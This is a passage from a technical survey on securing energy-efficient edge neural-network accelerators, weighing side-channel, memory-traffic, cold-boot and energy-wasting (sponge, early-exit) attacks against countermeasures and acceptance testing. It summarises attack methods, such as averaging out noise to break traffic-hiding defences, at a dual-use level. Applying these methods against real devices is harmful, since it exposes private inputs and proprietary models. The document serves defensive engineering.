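Weights are harder to recover than structure. Lee and colleagues cite an attempt to recover them from a commercial edge accelerator, which did not fully succeed even on very basic networks. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2023 attack that obtained both the structure and 8-bit weights of a convolutional network on an FPGA. But the paper's simulations suggest that current methods scale badly, because an error in one layer spoils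 the recovery of later ones. Nearly all the attacks it surveys also assume that the target has no countermeasures and that the attacker has a second, identical device to practise on.

An attacker who wants the weights may do better to read them directly from memory. Lee and colleagues describe a cold-boot attack on a commercial edge accelerator, in which chilling the host processor's RAM preserved its contents long enough to copy them. The attackers needed to know the file format, which can be public, and had to correct some bit errors to get a working network. Memory encryption stops this attack but not the attacks on traffic.

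An attacker may not need a probe on an FPGA, because two designs on the same chip share a power supply and one of them can contain a circuit that senses small changes in voltage. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, used such sensors to reconstruct private images and sounds while a neural network was processing them. The sensors also revealed how the designer had divided each layer's work among the arithmetic units. The attacks worked under different operating conditions and on different copies of the chip. A camera that runs only its maker's design is safe from a malicious design on the same chip, but a shared FPGA in a cloud server or an industrial gateway may not be.

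Networks that compute with brief pulses save energy by working only when a pulse arrives, so their power draw also depends on the input. In *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, Sapui (2026) simulated such networks on flexible circuits and could infer an input's class from the power draw. Adding random delays and dummy pulses reduced the leakage by up to 70% and used little extra power.

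### Making the device waste energy

In 2020, researchers described sponge examples, inputs designed to make a network use as much time or energy as possible. The network may still output the correct label, so a test of robust accuracy can miss the attack.

*Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020) deals with attacks of this kind on hardware that exploits zeros. An attacker can adapt PGD by replacing the loss with a smooth estimate of the number of non-zero activations. The more work a chip saves by skipping zeros, the more work such an attack can add. If 80% of activations are zero, a chip that skips all of them does a fifth of the multiplications. An attack that lowers the share of zeros to 60% doubles that number.

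Networks with early exits, which stop at the first classifier that is confident enough, came under attack soon afterwards. The attacker alters the picture so that several labels look about equally likely at every exit, which forces the network to run to the end. *A Model Stealing Attack Against Multi-Exit Networks* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2023) showed how to steal the confidence thresholds as well as the network's function. An attacker could use those thresholds to work out how uncertain each exit must be for the network to keep running. The timing leak also helps the attacker, since a slow response confirms that a trial picture got past the exits.

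Suppose a gate camera's full network needs 1.00 millijoule per picture. Adding an early exit lowers this to 0.30 mJ for easy pictures and raises it to 1.02 mJ for hard ones, which pass through the extra classifier without stopping. If 90% of pictures are easy, the average is

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.372 mJ

which is a saving of 63%. At ten pictures a second, a battery that holds 10 watt-hours (36,000 joules) could power the network for 112 days. If someone hangs a printed pattern opposite the camera that makes every picture hard, the battery lasts 41 days. A camera without the early exit would have lasted 42. These figures are invented and leave out the sensor and radio, which would make the difference smaller.

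Hard inputs can also cause missed deadlines. A car that receives a picture every 33.3 ms might take 12 ms to process an easy one and 40 ms to process a hard one. The average, again with 90% easy pictures, is 14.8 ms, well within the time available. If every picture is hard, the car falls another 6.7 ms behind with each one. After 100 pictures, or about four seconds, it is reacting to a scene that is 0.67 seconds old.

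Recent attacks tamper with the weights instead of the picture. In federated learning, many devices train a shared network by sending updates to its weights. Meyers describes work from 2025 in which one participant sends updates that raise the power use of FPGA accelerators while largely preserving accuracy. In 2026, Meyers and other researchers used a "power-wasting neural network" to cause faults remotely, presumably by lowering the supply voltage that the accelerator shares with other circuits. A manufacturer that accepts weights from outside should therefore measure both accuracy and energy per picture before and after every update.

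A hard limit on time or energy keeps the device running during such an attack. If the network has not finished within its budget, it gives the answer from the latest exit it has reached. The attacker can then force answers from early exits, so the designer needs to measure robust accuracy at every exit, not only the last. The designer should also size the battery and set the deadline for the worst case that the limit allows. Savings from quantisation and pruning are safer in this respect, because an attacker's image cannot restore weights that the designer has removed.

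### Hiding the memory traffic

Oblivious RAM, a technique from general-purpose computing, makes the visible sequence of memory addresses independent of the real one. It has a theoretical guarantee, but Lee and colleagues note that it adds a lot of memory delay and uses a lot of bandwidth. Few designers of edge accelerators could accept this, because these chips compress their data to save bandwidth. Designers have instead tried to hide the access pattern with less overhead, using methods such as shuffling accesses around layer boundaries, splitting one layer into several, and adding dummy reads and writes.

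Most of these disguises add noise to a quantity that never changes, so an attacker can remove the noise by averaging repeated measurements. Suppose a layer writes 20,000 bytes and the chip adds a random number of dummy bytes with a standard deviation of 1,000. Over 10,000 runs, the uncertainty in the average falls to 1,000/√10,000 = 10 bytes. The attacker then only has to subtract the average number of dummy bytes, which is often fixed by the design.

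In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) broke six earlier defences by combining such averaging with knowledge of built-in constants and educated guesses about typical layer sizes. This took at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate at no more than 8 to 10 hours on a real chip. One defence hid 1,568 real writes among 784 dummy ones, but later layers never read the dummy data, so an attacker could ignore it.

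Noise should work better for hiding a single picture, because the attacker gets only one measurement of it. A camera weakens this advantage by taking many nearly identical pictures of the same scene.

SparseLock and NeuroPlug use compression to hide the size of a layer's data. SparseLock divides the data into tiles, compresses and encrypts them, and packs them into fixed-size bins, which the chip always transfers whole. If a bin holds 4 kB, results that compress to 9 kB and 11 kB both take three bins, so the small size differences that HuffDuff relies on mostly disappear.

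With NeuroPlug, the attacker sees

traffic = *C* × *X* + *N*

where *X* is the real number of bytes, *C* is the compression ratio and *N* is added noise. Suppose the attacker averages the noise away and is left with 10,000 bytes. That could be 20,000 bytes compressed to a half or 12,500 compressed to 80%. The estimated effect on a whole network is to multiply the number of possible structures by about 10⁷⁰. An attacker who chooses the picture can predict the compression in the first few layers, so the design mixes extra random data into those.

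SparseLock ran about 47% faster than DNNCloak, an earlier protected design, and NeuroPlug ran 15% faster. A chip designer would still need to know how much energy each uses compared with an unprotected chip. The security estimates come from the defences' own designers, and the six broken defences are a reason to wait for an independent attack before trusting them. NeuroPlug is not designed to stop a probe like the one on the Edge TPU, because its threat model leaves out power and electromagnetic measurements.

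A smaller network can avoid the problem. The attack by Wu and colleagues needs at least one layer whose activations are too large for the on-chip memory. If all the activations and weights stay on the chip, someone watching the memory bus sees very little.

### Masking, encryption and trusted execution

Masking protects against power and electromagnetic measurements by splitting each number into random parts. With arithmetic modulo 256, the chip could store 5 as 200 and 61, because 200 + 61 = 261 and 261 − 256 = 5. Next time it might use 17 and 244. An attacker who learns only one part learns nothing about the 5. The chip can add the parts of different numbers separately, but to remove negative values it needs the sign of the whole number, and finding that sign without revealing it takes extra circuitry.

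Lee and colleagues report that a strong form of masking multiplied the energy use of one accelerator by 37.9. A redesign cut this to 5.5 times the unprotected energy, with 64% more area, by restricting the weights to powers of two, which turns each multiplication into a shift. The restriction barely affected accuracy on tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats, though larger networks might lose more. Shuffling the order of the multiplications has less overhead but still roughly doubles area and power.

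Masking also conflicts with skipping. A chip must detect a zero to skip it, but masking is meant to prevent the circuit's behaviour from revealing which values are zero. A masked chip will therefore usually have to do every multiplication, which adds the loss of the saving from skipping to the overhead of masking.

*MACPruning* (2025) proposed skipping work at random as a lightweight defence. This would also save energy, but the attack by Casalino and colleagues showed that the choice of what to skip can leak information.

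Encryption hides the contents of DRAM but leaves addresses, sizes and timing visible. Many processors also leak information through the ciphertext because they encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program keeps a running total in memory and adds one product at a time. If the ciphertext does not change after an addition, the product was zero, so an attacker learns something about the weight or the activation without decrypting anything.

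In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to turn records of such repeats into weights for a substitute network. They tested it on networks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read. The attacker did not need to know the target network's structure or send it any inputs. Watching one run was enough when the target chose between two labels. Across more than 8,000 sets of recovered weights, the substitutes reached 77 to 97% accuracy.

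The attack works best on AMD's SEV, where a hostile host can read the ciphertext. Park, Kong and colleagues note in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that a patch exists for SEV and that some Intel systems use non-deterministic encryption. But Yuan and colleagues list the encryption in Arm's confidential computing architecture as deterministic. Anyone who can tap the memory bus can also read ciphertext on any chip.

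Including a counter in the encryption closes this leak because each write then produces a new ciphertext. Counters usually need extra memory and time, but Lee and colleagues report that the regular pattern of memory accesses on accelerators makes counters much easier to manage. Dynamic skipping makes the pattern less regular, so it may reduce that advantage.

Trusted execution also leaks information through timing. Park and colleagues attacked networks inside Intel's SGX by interrupting the processor after nearly every instruction and timing each one. They recovered the networks' structure but not their weights. Accuracy was 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite, a common choice on edge devices, and 93.6% and 97.3% for two other software libraries. The attacker needs full control of the operating system but no physical access.

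### When protection cancels the saving

| Countermeasure | Leak it closes | Leak that remains | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding every response to the longest time | Response time | Power, memory traffic | 7.24% more delay on average in one server test |
| Turning off zero-skipping | Time differences caused by zeros | Layer structure, power | Up to 25% more energy per operation and twice the delay on AMX |
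| SparseLock or NeuroPlug | Sizes and patterns in memory traffic | Power, electromagnetic emission | Faster than DNNCloak; cost against an unprotected chip not established |
| Masking | Values in power and emission | Layer structure | 5.5 to 37.9 times the energy |
| Encryption with counters | Contents of DRAM | Addresses, sizes, timing | Cipher circuit, counters, extra reads |
| Trusted execution | Direct reading by other software | Instruction timing; repeated ciphertext in some designs | Depends on the processor |

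Asher and colleagues tested padding on records with similar sparsity, so the slowest response was not much slower than the average. Response times vary much more on devices with early exits. In the car example, padding every answer to 40 ms would increase the average delay of 14.8 ms by 170%. Padding would keep most of the energy saving, because the chip can idle while it waits. But someone with a meter on the power cable would see when the chip began to idle.

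To hide the difference from the meter, the device must do the full work every time. In the gate camera, that takes 1.02 mJ per picture, compared with 1.00 mJ for a network with no early exit, so a designer who needs to hide the difference should remove the exit. Likewise, a device whose power draw must not reveal the input should not use zero-skipping, although turning it off still leaves smaller differences that depend on the data.

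Masking requires an even larger energy saving. Because it multiplies energy use by 5.5, an optimised chip must use less than 18% of the original chip's energy before masking is added if the masked version is to use less than the unprotected original. If the original would have needed masking too, the optimisation is still worthwhile provided it works on masked values, as quantisation and structured pruning generally do.

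The energy savings a designer can keep therefore depend on the threat model. If the attacker can only time responses over a network, padding and a limit on running time are probably enough, and the device can keep skipping work. If the attacker can reach the memory bus but not the chip, the best option is a neural network that fits in on-chip memory, and the next best is hiding the memory traffic. If the attacker can attach a probe, and the pictures or the neural network are valuable enough to justify protecting them from it, the designer should look for savings that are the same for every input.

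## Combining the choices and accepting the finished device

A finished device usually combines several of these changes. A gate camera might use pruned 8-bit weights, approximate multipliers and low-voltage memory, plus an integrity check against tampering. The designer can't work out its energy use or security by adding up published results, because the studies start from different reference devices and one change can cancel the effect of another.

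### Why the effects don't add up

The choice of reference device can greatly change a reported saving. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes FPGA accelerators that recognise vehicles and ships in radar images, and reports up to 169.7 times better energy efficiency. That figure compares an uncompressed 32-bit AlexNet on a server processor, which used 848 millijoules per image, with a pruned 8-bit version on the FPGA, which used 5 millijoules. When the FPGA and the 8-bit weights were kept the same, pruning cut the energy from 25 to 5 millijoules, a factor of five. On a graphics card, pruning the 8-bit AlexNet for vehicle images raised the energy from 29 to 32 millijoules. A designer who multiplied the 169.7 by another paper's saving from quantisation would count quantisation twice.

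One step can also undo another. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, then tried different steps. The attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Step after adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (32 bits) | 77.1% | 46.4% |
| 8 bits, post-training quantisation | 77.0% | 46.6% |
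| 8 bits, quantisation-aware training on ordinary pictures | 90.5% | 0.03% |
| 8 bits, quantisation-aware training on adversarial examples | 77.4% | 47.4% |
| 32 bits, more training on ordinary pictures | 90.9% | 0.00% |

The last row shows that the extra training, not the rounding, caused the damage. A designer who checked only clean accuracy would see a gain of 13 points and probably ship the network. The same could happen whenever someone retrains a robust network for another reason, such as recovering accuracy after pruning or working around faulty memory cells.

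Training on adversarial examples avoids the loss, but the paper reports a sevenfold time overhead. A faster option is to train the quantised network to imitate a robust one. An 8-bit network trained this way, with only 1% of the training data, kept 45.7% accuracy under attack.

Li and colleagues also trace many contradictions between earlier studies to such differences in procedure. Networks without adversarial training looked more robust at lower precision, but only against very weak attacks.

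Other conflicts are easier to foresee, such as those between masking and zero-skipping or between low-voltage memory and checksums.

### Pruning, adversarial training and faults in one experiment

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, from August 2026, is a rare test of three of these factors together. The researchers adversarially trained a network with three convolutional layers to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. They then removed 0 to 80% of its weights, smallest first, and retrained it. To simulate faults, they set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero. They repeated the experiment five times with different random starting weights.

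The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five runs, in per cent. The attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3.

| Weights pruned | Under attack, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | Under attack, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 80.9 ± 13.8 | 71.1 ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3 | 89.1 ± 7.0 | 79.0 ± 7.4 |
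| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

Without faults, the network kept about 90% accuracy under attack at every pruning level, but with 80% of the weights faulty, its accuracy fell close to chance at every level.

Five runs are too few to tell whether moderate pruning protects against faults, as the results in the middle of the range suggest. At 40% faults, the unpruned network and the one with 40% of its weights removed differ by 23 points in clean accuracy, with a standard error of about 14 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −15 to +62. Reducing the standard error for the unpruned network alone to 5 points would take about 39 runs.

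Adversarial training had a clearer effect. On clean pictures, adversarially trained networks lost accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, and the gap became noticeable when the fault rate exceeded 20%. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training pictures and faults push it back, but the experiment did not test this directly.

These results are weak evidence about larger networks, because MNIST is an easy task and a network for it has far more weights than it needs. Setting a weight to zero is also a mild fault, since it only removes that weight's contribution, whereas flipping a high bit can add a large wrong one. This may be why pruning did increase sensitivity in Guillemé and colleagues' 8-bit networks. Few manufacturers would ship a chip with 20% of its weights stuck, so the gap might not matter in practice even for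 this network. A designer should still test the fault tolerance of an adversarially trained network rather than rely on results for an ordinary one.

### The order of the design steps

The 2021 framework by Shafique and colleagues has five steps:

1. Create a compact network and protect its training from tampering.
2. Reduce the energy used by memory and arithmetic, including through approximation and power management.
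3. Add protection against hardware faults, such as fault-aware training and range limits.
4. Secure the hardware against side channels and malicious circuits.
5. Protect the inputs during use, for example with noise filters.

The checks after steps 2 to 4 cover only accuracy, memory, power and energy, so a network could pass them even after losing all its robustness to adversarial examples.

In the later method by Dave and colleagues, a library of circuit components records how each component affects security and reliability, along with its area, delay and energy, so the design search can reject an efficient design that leaks information early on. After manufacture, engineers test each chip to map its permanent faults, assign the least important weights to the faulty parts, retrain the network if that is not enough, and finally limit the range of the activations.

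That sequence puts retraining near the end, after the adversarial training in step 1. If the retraining uses only ordinary pictures, it could remove the network's robustness just as in Li and colleagues' experiment. The designer therefore needs to return to earlier tests after certain steps:

- After requantising or retraining, repeat the attacks on the input and the comparison that looks for backdoors.
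- After adding range limits, check again for gradient masking, because a clipped activation has no useful derivative.
- After changing the number format or pruning ratio, measure again how many memory errors the network tolerates, then reconsider the voltage.
- After adding any protection, recalculate the energy and the longest response time.

Because the network can still change after the circuits are final, the designer should base the circuit choices on several plausible networks and leave some margin in memory size and voltage for the one that ships.

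### Studies that optimise several goals at once

Wickramasinghe and colleagues' method builds one of these returns into the pruning itself. It starts with an adversarially trained network and gives every channel a score:

priority = hardware saving / (importance + a small constant)

The program removes the channel with the highest priority, attacks the network with 20 steps of PGD, and repeats. It stops when robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its original value. The remaining networks then get ten rounds of adversarial training and conversion to 8 bits, then another attack. For AlexNet on vehicle images, the size fell from 228 to 12.5 MB and robust accuracy from 75.4% to 73.1%.

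The 5% limit applies to a small set of images during pruning, so it does not guarantee the final result. One network, which the team pruned for speed on a smaller FPGA, fell from 75.7% to 70.8%, a relative loss of 6.5%. The final test also used only the PGD attack, which gives weak evidence of an 8-bit network's robustness.

In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) combined voltage reduction with protection against the arithmetic errors it causes. They simulated a robot whose language model plans tasks and whose smaller network controls each movement. At 0.75 volts instead of the normal 0.9, the unprotected robot almost always failed. A circuit that replaces impossibly large results with zero restored 71% of the error-free success rate. Multiplying the planner's weights by a fixed matrix, which spreads out the planner's unusually large activations, raised this to 97%. The two measures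 work better together because smaller activations let the circuit use a tighter limit.

A third measure lowers the controller's voltage when the next movement matters little. This saves energy but may create new weaknesses. The voltage depends on what the robot sees, so power measurements might reveal when it is doing something critical. An altered image might also cause the system to lower the voltage at the wrong moment. Xie and colleagues tested random errors, not attacks, and assumed that error correction handles memory errors.

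*RAPID-DNN* (2026) divides a network's layers between two different accelerators to balance delay, energy and fault tolerance. On simulated accelerators, it improved the fault tolerance of five image networks with modest overheads. A designer who needs low energy, fault tolerance and resistance to attack will have to measure all three on the actual device.

### An energy budget for the whole device

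In an invented example, an accelerator uses 100 units of energy per picture, with 30 for arithmetic, 40 for SRAM and 30 for DRAM. Lowering the memory voltage cuts SRAM energy by 30%, which saves 12 units. If the protection this requires uses 5 units, the net saving is 7 units.

The gain is sensitive to each assumption. The table changes one at a time:

| Assumption | Saving | Cost of protection | Net gain |
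|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| SRAM uses 15 units and arithmetic 55 | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| The lower voltage saves only 10% of SRAM energy | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| The protection runs three times as often | 12 | 15 | −3 |

With a 30% saving and a protection cost of 5 units, the device breaks even when SRAM uses 16.7 units.

Savings also shrink when they affect the same part. If the designer first moves from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and this halves SRAM energy to 20 units, lowering the voltage then saves 6 units instead of 12. After subtracting the energy used for protection, the gain is only 1 unit.

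In Xie and colleagues' simulated chip, arithmetic took 62 to 67% of the energy in the planners and 78 to 79% in the controllers. Their measures saved an average of 40.6% of the arithmetic energy, which reduced the chip's total energy by 29.5 to 37.3% and extended the robot's battery life by an estimated 15 to 30%. On a chip with the controllers' energy split, a 30% cut in SRAM energy could save at most 7% of the total, even if all the memory energy went to SRAM.

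The overhead of protection varies even more. Xie and colleagues' circuit for removing impossible results increased power use by 0.10%, while running every calculation twice and comparing the answers had at least a twofold overhead.

Correcting mistakes also uses energy. In the robot study, too low a voltage raised the energy per task because the robot needed more steps. Suppose the reference camera has to process a second picture for 2% of its decisions and the optimised camera for 10%. The reference camera then uses 100 × 1.02 = 102 units per decision and the optimised one uses 93 × 1.10 = 102.3, so the optimised camera no longer saves energy.

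### Accepting the finished device

The acceptance test should use the exact file and chip that customers will get, because the software that prepares a network for a chip can change the network's behaviour without the designer noticing. In *Quant-Trim in Practice*, Dhahri and Urban (2025) ran the same ResNet-50 on two manufacturers' accelerators. Its accuracy was 64.3% on one and 62.7% on the other, compared with 62.3% for the 32-bit reference. However, the output scores from the more accurate chip differed more from the reference scores, with a mean squared error of 0.040 against 0.021. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, so the test should also compare labels and scores with the reference for each picture.

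Before testing, the manufacturer should write down the threats, the reference device, the pass limits, and the versions of the file, conversion software, chip and firmware. The tests below are in a suitable order for the gate camera, and their limits are examples that each manufacturer would have to adapt.

| Test | Voltage and temperature | Example pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File check, backdoor scan, comparison with the original network | Normal | Signature matches; no unexplained group of new errors |
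| 2. Agreement between chip and simulation | All nine combinations | Same label on 98% of clean and attacked pictures |
| 3. Clean, blurred, foggy and dark pictures | All nine | Loss of at most 1 point on clean pictures, 3 on the others |
| 4. Attacks on the input | All nine | Security cost below 5 points at the upper end of its 95% interval |
| 5. Bit flips and forbidden voltages | Lowest voltage, hot and cold | Device detects every change within a second and refuses every forbidden setting |
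| 6. Timing, power and memory traffic | Normal, then lowest voltage | Attacker guesses the label at most 30% of the time (chance is 25%) |
| 7. Energy and response time, all protections on | Highest voltage, hot | At most 93% of the reference energy; no missed deadlines |

The nine combinations pair each of the lowest, normal and highest permitted voltages with each of the lowest, normal and highest rated temperatures. Both temperature extremes matter because some low-voltage circuits fail first when cold and others when hot. Energy use is usually highest at high voltage and high temperature because more current leaks through the transistors.

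Acceptance testing starts with the tests that take the least effort, because a failure there makes the later results worthless. It ends with an energy measurement, because any repair to the design can change how much energy the device uses.

The third test, which measures accuracy on corrupted or unfamiliar images, is easy to overlook. It matters because fog will affect a camera far more often than an attacker will. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that post-training quantisation can greatly reduce accuracy on such images while preserving it on clean ones.

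In the fourth test, engineers run the chip on images from adaptive, gradient-free and transfer attacks. These should include visible patches, which Guesmi found much less affected by low precision than faint noise. Transfer attacks should be included even if the network was adversarially trained. Costa and Pinto found that the protection from the training-based defences they tried survived conversion to 8 bits, but none of those defences stopped adversarial examples from transferring between precisions. Under the example limit, the device with a security cost of 7 points and an interval of 4.6 to 9.4 would fail.

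For the fifth test, engineers should flip bits throughout the stored file, including in the biases and other high-precision numbers that Abumandour and colleagues attacked. They should also alter the program code.

At 100 pictures a second, replaying 10,000 pictures takes 100 seconds, so testing 30 chips one after another at nine combinations takes 7.5 hours, plus the time to heat and cool them. Even if all 30 pass, about 10% of production chips could still be bad, at 95% confidence. Every camera should therefore run a short set of pictures with known answers at its lowest permitted voltage before it leaves the factory.

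Tests with random errors also need enough repetitions. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, the measured success rate was 85.0% after 20 trials, 92.5% after 80 and 89.5% after 200. If the test had required a success rate of at least 90%, the device could have failed at 20 trials, passed at 80 and failed at 200.

### When to test again

A European standard for AI security, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), now covers part of this process. National standards organisations reviewed and approved it, according to CADE, a digital-policy project. One requirement, as summarised in Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, is to treat a major update as a significant system change and reassess security.

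Even a small update to an edge accelerator can count as "major". For example, a new version of the conversion software may change how every weight is rounded without changing the file size. The manufacturer should repeat the whole procedure for any new network file, conversion software or chip revision. It should repeat tests 2, 5, 6 and 7 if it changes memory supplier, and tests 2 to 7 if it changes voltage or clock settings. After a new attack is published, engineers should add it to the relevant test and run that test on every model still in use.

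A rise in corrected memory errors in the field is one trigger for retesting. It may be a sign of attack, but it may also mean that the chip is ageing and the original results no longer hold. The manufacturer can keep a few cameras running in a hot chamber, where they age faster than those on customers' gates, and repeat the second test on them every few months.
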